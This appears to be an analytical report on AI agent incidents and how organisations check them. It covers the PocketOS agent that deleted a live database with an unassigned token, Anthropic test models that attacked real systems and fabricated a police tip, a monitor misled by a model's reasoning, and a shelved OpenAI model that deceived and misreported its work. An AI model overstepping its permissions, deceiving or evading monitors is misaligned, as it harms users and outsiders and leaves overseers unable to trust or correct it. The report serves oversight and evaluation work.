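PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in about nine seconds. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives that date. It matches the account of the company's founder, Crane, who wrote on Saturday in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon". Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday.

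The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when its login details failed to match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems, but that volume held the live data. The agent deleted it using an access token, a kind of password for programs, from a file unrelated to its task.

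Crane does not describe any earlier run of success with the agent. He attributes his confidence to the quality of the setup: the best and most expensive model he could buy, safety rules written into the project's configuration, and Cursor's advertised protections against destructive actions. In Lee and See's terms, he was relying on what the designers said the system was for, not on its past performance. PocketOS may well have had months of good results that Crane saw no reason to mention, but his account gives no evidence that complacency after success led to the loss.

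One remark in the account connects confidence with tests. Crane says he contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. By his account, Cooper replied that such a deletion shouldn't be possible and added, "We have evals for this." Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves. If Railway had such tests and they were passing, the tests failed to detect this route to a deletion. Still, a reply sent in the first minutes of a crisis is weak evidence of what a company believed beforehand, and Cooper may simply have been astonished.

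Two of the things nobody had checked concerned the hosting. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete stored data. He says he would never have kept it in a file if he had known. Railway also stored the backups in the same volume as the data, and its documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. An engineer could have discovered both facts without having a view on how reliable AI agents are.

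Comparing the agent with a tired employee helps separate misplaced trust in an agent from weak access control. An employee who held the same token and mistook the live volume for a test copy could have done the same damage just as fast. A narrower token would have prevented the damage in both cases, and a separate recent backup would have made PocketOS's interruption much shorter. But the agent was also at fault. It took a token it had not been given for the task and destroyed something nobody had asked it to touch, when it could have stopped and reported the mismatch.

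TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* notes that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. He had an interest in doing so, since his customers had lost their bookings and he had already contacted lawyers. He described Railway's and Cursor's failures at length but said much less about PocketOS's decision to rely on backups it had not looked into. Whatever his motives, however, other customers could check his technical complaints against Railway's documentation.

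Crane's use of the agent's "confession" is less convincing. When he asked the agent why it had carried out the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed that only the staging environment would be affected, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this as the agent testifying against itself. The deletion happened and the rules existed, but a language model's explanation after the fact may not describe what produced the action.

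Crane also lists earlier failures by Cursor's agents. In December 2025, after an agent had kept running commands despite being told to run nothing, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict what the agent could do. Crane doesn't say whether he knew of these failures in April. If he did, he tolerated a known warning much as Lemkin had. But he may have found them while writing his post, in which case they aren't evidence of what he believed before the loss.

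The failure was apparent immediately, and on Saturday morning renters arrived to collect cars for which the rental companies had no records. PocketOS used a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. His post describes the situation 30 hours after the loss, when Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Five days after the post, Leib (2026) reported for ABC in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the data had been recovered.

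Crane called for tokens limited to one purpose, backups stored apart from the data, and confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete by itself. A company could adopt all three without deciding how much to trust its agents.

### Anthropic and the tests that reached the internet

Lemkin and Crane wanted their agents to build things, whereas Anthropic was testing its models' capabilities when four of them broke into real outside systems. Anthropic published an assessment of the four incidents in September 2026. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which the model has to retrieve hidden data from a target machine. An outside partner had built the exercises. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

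The agents caused real but narrow damage. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to that of the exercise's fictional target. An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other outside systems after failing to abort its task.

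In these exercises, Anthropic was relying on the isolation of the test network, not on the models' good behavior, because it had told the models to attack. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked, and the assessment does not say that earlier tests without incident had led anyone to relax it. On this evidence, the cause was an unnoticed fault in access control, combined with the models behaving worse than Anthropic expected.

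Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, and disclosed them on July 30. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. No alarm had revealed any of the four. For about seven months, the lack of reported problems was very weak evidence that none had occurred, because the company was so unlikely to notice one.

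Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same conduct. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details. Anthropic had published both examples, so it knew about this kind of behavior but underestimated it. Its pre-release checks had not shown how serious the problem was. They had never included a security exercise with no permitted solution and mixed evidence about whether the environment was real. Anthropic says the incidents changed its view of how much harm these known faults can do.

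The internal research model first concluded that it was working on a complete replica of the internet. It later concluded that its targets were real and stopped the attack. Someone who read only that transcript might have credited the model with good judgment. But when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the same run, it continued the attack most of the time. The original run was a near miss like the ones Dillon and Tinsley studied. Organizations can rarely replay their near misses, and Anthropic could do so only because the whole run was recorded.

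Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think the real internet was part of the exercise. By September it had experimented with the transcripts and no longer accepted this explanation. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real did little to change its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It conceded that its July report had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their situation.

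The same caution applies to the confession at PocketOS and to automated checks that rely on a model's written reasoning. Anthropic tested a new monitor of this kind on the old transcripts and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that nothing was real, and the monitor treated this as true.

If Anthropic had treated the failure as only operational, it could have stopped at isolating its network better. The later diagnosis also called for changes to its models and tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also added the missing type of exercise to its pre-release tests. In a simulated version of that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared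 with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

### The false police tip

After these incidents, Anthropic widened its search to less serious conduct and published the results in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considers the effects minimal and the conduct much less serious than the break-ins.

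On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

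Anthropic had therefore considered what could go wrong on a live website and listed most of it in its prohibitions. It relied on the model's judgment for the rest, and the model invented a witness. Neither Anthropic's account nor the press reports suggest that earlier harmless runs had encouraged the company to leave this gap. The gap looks like an ordinary oversight, made worse by a connection to real websites that the task may not have needed. A count of completed tasks would probably have included the false tip as a success, since the model had completed a task it invented.

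CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They hadn't known about the tip until then, and they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter kept detectives from wasting time on the tip, but it also removed the most likely way for anyone outside Anthropic to notice the tip.

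Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that most of the cases came to light through a review of old transcripts that began in July. In another case, the operator of a link-shortening service contacted Anthropic. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. It is also changing its training to make models less likely to work around a restriction when they cannot complete a task.

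### Which failures become public

A missing database is among the easiest failures to notice. Lemkin found his within about a day and Crane within minutes, and many people wanted to read their stories. The break-ins and the police tip took weeks or months to find, and came out because a company searched its millions of stored transcripts. Few companies that use agents have done anything similar. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to quiet problems such as insecure or unmaintainable code, which visible success is most likely to hide.

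Those who reported the incidents also have interests. Crane wanted his suppliers to accept responsibility, and Lemkin had an audience to keep. Rijo points out that Anthropic wrote the October report, conducted the investigation and sells the models concerned. This is a good reason to be cautious about its judgment that the effects were minimal, but less of a reason to doubt the September assessment, which replaced a comfortable explanation with a more damaging one. However, Anthropic also cites the incidents to support its view that the industry should pace the development of advanced AI, so alarming findings are of some use to it too.

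Neither Lemkin nor Crane says how many tasks their agents had completed without trouble, and the October report doesn't give the number of incidents or of runs that Anthropic reviewed. The September assessment is a rare exception. Another is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which gives the number of runs. It covers the UK AISI's finding, from its own testing, that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the permitted scope and affected real people and organizations. Together, the two assessments show how much an incident rate depends on the total used to calculate it.

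| Runs examined | Runs with harmful or unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs of one security exercise with Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Anthropic's first search, of security tests where internet access seemed possible | 6 of about 141,000 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search, including training runs and tests unrelated to security | 7 of about 481 million | About 1 in 69 million |

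AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no chance to reach an outside system. The lowest figure would mislead a company that gives its agents an open connection, just as the highest would mislead one that keeps them isolated. The counts also cover incidents of different severity, because Anthropic searched for break-ins while AISI counted any action beyond the permitted scope that affected outsiders. Four of Anthropic's seven runs were repeats of one exercise against the same target, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

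The lack of uneventful cases matters even more for the claim that success leads to looser control. Imagine 1,000 companies, 600 of which gave their agents wider permissions after good results. If 2% of each group has a serious incident, 12 of the 20 incidents will follow a widening of permissions. A journalist who studied all 20 could easily conclude that overconfidence was the usual cause, even though the wider permissions made no difference. If the wider permissions had doubled the risk, 24 of 32 incidents would have followed a widening. To tell these two situations apart, the journalist would need to know how many companies had widened their agents' permissions without a serious incident.

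Agents sometimes also cause damage before their users have seen much success from them. Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through a terminal, deleted Anurag Gupta's files while he was only trying it out. A new user can lose data through an agent's mistake and a missing safeguard, without having become overconfident in the agent.

Companies could supply better evidence if, each time they widened an agent's permissions or dropped a review, they recorded when and why they did it and which results they relied on. They would have to include changes that turned out well, since nobody has a reason to write postmortems about those. Researchers could then compare companies that loosened control after similar runs of success, including the many where nothing went wrong.

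## How can an organization check what it does not see?

Before a company gives an AI agent more freedom, it can list the qualities it cares about and, for each one, write down what evidence it has, who would notice a failure, and how soon. The table shows how a team might do this for an agent with 1,000 merged changes and no known security incident.

| Quality | Evidence so far | Who would notice a failure | How soon |
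|---|---|---|---|
| Doing what the customer asked | Passing tests, and customers using the features | Customers and the engineers on call | Minutes to days |
| Security | No known incident in 1,000 changes | An attacker, an outside researcher or nobody | Months, if ever |
| Maintainability | Reviewers' comments on some changes | The next engineer to work on the code | Months |
| Honest reporting | None, because nobody compares reports with session logs | An engineer who relies on a false report | Days, if ever |
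| Staying within permissions | A record of blocked requests | The owner of whatever the agent touched | Seconds to months |

The last two columns show that the evidence on security is weaker than it looks. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) cites an IBM figure that organizations take an average of 181 days to discover a data breach. If the team merged its changes evenly over ten months, only about 400 of them have been in use for longer than that. Suppose that one security flaw in ten leads to a breach that somebody discovers in that time. The clean record is then about as informative as a perfect inspection of 40 changes that found no flaws. The 3/n rule puts the upper 95% bound on the share of flawed changes at 7.5%, so the record can't rule out 70 flawed changes.

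The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but a manager who finds it too pessimistic now has to suggest a better one. Writing down the evidence can also show that a firm conclusion rests on very little. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development, because the model could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were no longer informative because its models had reached the top of the scale.

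### Auditing a random sample

Specialists can improve the evidence on security most directly by thoroughly inspecting a random sample of merged changes and counting the flawed ones.

If specialists can spot every defect and find none in about 300 samples, the defect rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. If they catch only 60% of defects, they need to find none in about 500 samples to reach the same conclusion.

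| Defect rate to rule out | Clean samples needed if specialists catch every defect | If they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

At 45 minutes per change, 300 inspections take one specialist about six weeks and 500 take about ten. Few teams could spare the time for the inspections in the last row, so an audit is a poor way to show that a catastrophic failure is rarer than one in 1,000. Restricting what the agent can do makes more sense for harm that serious.

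The team can save time by sorting the changes first. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 affect logins, payments or the rules on who may see which records. Specialists could inspect all 100 of these and a random 60 of the other 900, which would take about three weeks. If they found no defects, they could put an upper limit of about 5% on the defect rate among the other 900, assuming they missed nothing. They should report the results for the two groups separately, because a combined figure would describe neither.

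An audit that finds a flaw is often more useful than a clean one. One flaw in 300 audited changes raises the upper bound on the flaw rate from 1% to about 1.6%, but it also gives engineers a specific mistake to look for in the 700 that were not audited. Forty near-identical library updates in the sample count for little more than one, and engineers must draw a new sample when the model changes.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

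A company has to test its specialists to know whether they catch 60% of defects. It can plant known flaws in real changes and mix those changes into the specialists' ordinary work. For example, it could remove the line that checks whether a customer may open an invoice. If the specialists find 12 of 20 planted flaws, the estimate is 60%, but with so few flaws the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 78%. If they catch only 39%, the audit would need about 770 clean samples instead of 500.

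The planted flaws have to resemble real ones. A reviewer who spots every missing check may still overlook a flaw like the one in Django, where the timing of a reply revealed which usernames existed. The company also needs a reliable way to stop planted flaws from reaching production.

An organization can also estimate how many flaws it has missed by having two specialists inspect the same changes separately. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first specialist caught 6 of the second's 10, or 60%, so the first list's 12 flaws are probably about 60% of the total, which would be about 20. Together the two found 16, so about 4 remain. If both specialists tend to miss the same flaws, the true number is higher.

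Asking tired reviewers to review more changes may add nothing. The strength of a clean audit depends on the number of changes reviewed multiplied by the share of defects that reviewers catch. In 100 hours, a specialist who spends 45 minutes on each change and catches 60% of defects reviews 133 changes, equivalent to 80 perfect inspections. A specialist who spends 20 minutes on each and catches 25% reviews 300 changes, equivalent to 75.

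Planted flaws might help with reviewers' fatigue. People in the flight-simulator experiment missed more faults when the automation was consistently reliable, and a reviewer who expects to find something may stay more alert. But planted flaws take time that reviewers could spend on real ones. If managers use the results to rank individuals, reviewers will have a reason to hunt for the planted flaws and neglect the rest.

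### Tests the agent has not seen

An agent that sees which tests it failed and tries again is working toward passing those tests. A company can hold back a second set of tests and run them only after the agent has finished. One hidden test might check whether a logged-in customer can open another customer's invoice. If 95% of changes pass the ordinary tests and 80% pass the hidden ones, the 15-point gap suggests how much the ordinary tests overstate the quality of the work, provided the two sets are about equally hard.

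A hidden test stops being hidden as soon as an engineer pastes its result into the agent's instructions, so the company has to keep writing new ones. Models may also recognize that they are being tested, so hidden tests should look like ordinary work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being tested among the reasons that tests of a finished model are not enough.

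Audit scores can become proxies in the same way. If a company rewards teams for clean audits, they will learn what the auditors look for, and may remove hardcoded passwords but leave timing flaws. The company can change auditors, vary what they examine, and occasionally pay outsiders to attack the software. If the audit score keeps improving while outsiders find as many flaws as before, the score no longer measures security.

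### Which near misses US airlines learned from

Audits examine finished work, but a log of near misses can show how harm almost happened. Evidence from aviation suggests that keeping such a log is not enough, because organizations learn from some kinds of near miss and ignore others.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied US airlines using data from 1990 to 2007. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports that airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from a near miss only when it fit a recognized category that people knew had caused accidents before.

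Madsen and colleagues give the example of Southwest Flight 1455, which ran off the end of a runway at Burbank, California, in March 2000, went through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach, although the runway was short for that type of aircraft. Earlier landings after the same kind of approach had all looked like successes.

The airlines were already very safe, so the study points to missed chances to improve rather than carelessness. Madsen told The Daily Universe that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry. If so, software companies probably do worse. An agent that nearly crashes a payment service will get a thorough review, because everyone knows that crashes are costly. An agent that reads a password file it did not need may get no review, because nothing bad has ever come of this at that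 company.

Even good counts of near misses can be hard to interpret. Georgetown University describes a month of surveillance data from four airports, in which no aircraft collided on the taxiways but some came within three seconds of colliding. Atlanta had the most of these cases, with 21, and Memphis had 5. But Atlanta had far more traffic, so its rate was lower, at about 1 in 12,000 encounters between aircraft, compared with about 1 in 3,300 at Memphis. The university also says that near collisions were 31% more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but its own counts give Atlanta a slightly lower rate. The counts also can't show whether an airport with many close calls is more dangerous or better at handling aircraft that are close together, a question that Madsen and colleagues raise.

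A log of an agent's near misses should record the failures, the number of opportunities for failure, and what prevented the harm. Van Steen and colleagues sort cybersecurity near misses by whether a person or a system prevented the harm, and whether it did so by acting or by not acting. If a permission rule blocked an agent from deleting a table, the safeguard worked, but if the deletion failed only because the database was offline, the company was lucky and still has something to fix.

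Outsiders may find a near miss reassuring. Van Steen and colleagues cite a study in which investors valued companies more highly after a near miss with ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays, than when there had been no attack. They also review proposals for confidential reporting and legal protection that would make people more willing to admit near misses. An LSE review of Macrae's *Close Calls*, a book about aviation investigators, likewise credits rules that make it easier to report errors in a field sensitive to misconduct. Van Steen and colleagues find that most organizations still respond to cybersecurity incidents after they happen.

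### Widening permissions one at a time

A company that lets an agent merge code without review and gives it access to the billing system in the same week will not know which decision to reverse if failures rise. It is better for the company to change one permission at a time and decide beforehand what result would lead it to reverse the change.

The company can learn more by choosing at random which teams get the new permission first. Suppose half of the teams stop reviewing simple changes and the other half continue. If the failure rate rose from 2% to 6%, the company would need about 370 changes in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 changes in each half, or 38 weeks if each half made 100 changes a week. Both sample sizes assume that changes fail independently, so differences between the teams would increase them. The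 comparison also covers only failures that somebody notices, so both halves would still need a security audit.

A permission can allow more than its owner thinks, as PocketOS found with its token. Before relying on a limit, an engineer should test it on a disposable copy of the system by using the agent's own access to try what the limit is supposed to prevent.

There is still little evidence that any of these checks reduces harm from agents. The best support comes from companies that looked for hidden failures and found some, as Anthropic did when it searched its old transcripts. These cases show that checking can find such failures, but not how many it prevents.

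### Outsiders inside AI companies

Companies that buy agents can't see how developers train them or what developers find in their own tests. Until recently, outside evaluators saw little of this either, since they often tested only a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argues that such testing comes too late because a developer may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The risk also depends partly on the developer's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model.

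In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The six-person team uses Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasized that Anthropic can't veto the team's reports. Anthropic can, however, require redactions.

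METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust much of METR's reasoning without being able to check it.

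Access still revealed something the public could not have known. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the figures in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was accurate but left out how close the estimate was to two.

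OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving four organizations, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them published their terms, and the table compares these with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
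| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited by agreed rules | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for signs that models undermine the training or controls meant to keep them safe. Apollo will look at training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models, and at whether reading a model's reasoning could reveal such behavior.

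*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce, a nonprofit, assesses the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee will learn things about internal-only models that the public will not.

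OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four organizations credible and their investigations valuable, but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, though the details are not final.

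Funding is another problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. But its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in AI looking safe enough to use.

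Evaluators need skill as well as access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, stressed the need for expert evaluators and repeatable tests, EconoTimes reported. Other researchers can check a repeatable test without being on site.

An ordinary company could adopt Transluce's practice of reporting refused requests for access. If its internal auditors list every log or system they asked to see but could not, executives will know which parts of a clean audit have no evidence to support them.

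### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was promising by the usual visible measures. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

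OpenAI shelved a new model despite its abilities because of how it behaved in tests of honest reporting and staying within permissions. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond a request without checking back for directions. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that it could fail to give an accurate account of what it had done.

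The decision shows that organizations do not always let visible success settle the matter. It was probably easier because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and still had a strong product to sell. A company whose only agent failed such a test would face a harder choice. This is also a single case, and a developer that releases a model despite poor results has little reason to announce those results.

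Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but objects that a private company should not decide alone whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of its own tests, and would have had to do the same if OpenAI had declared the model safe. OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. That is encouraging, but without a score for GPT-6.1 Astra on the same scenarios, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the delay helped.
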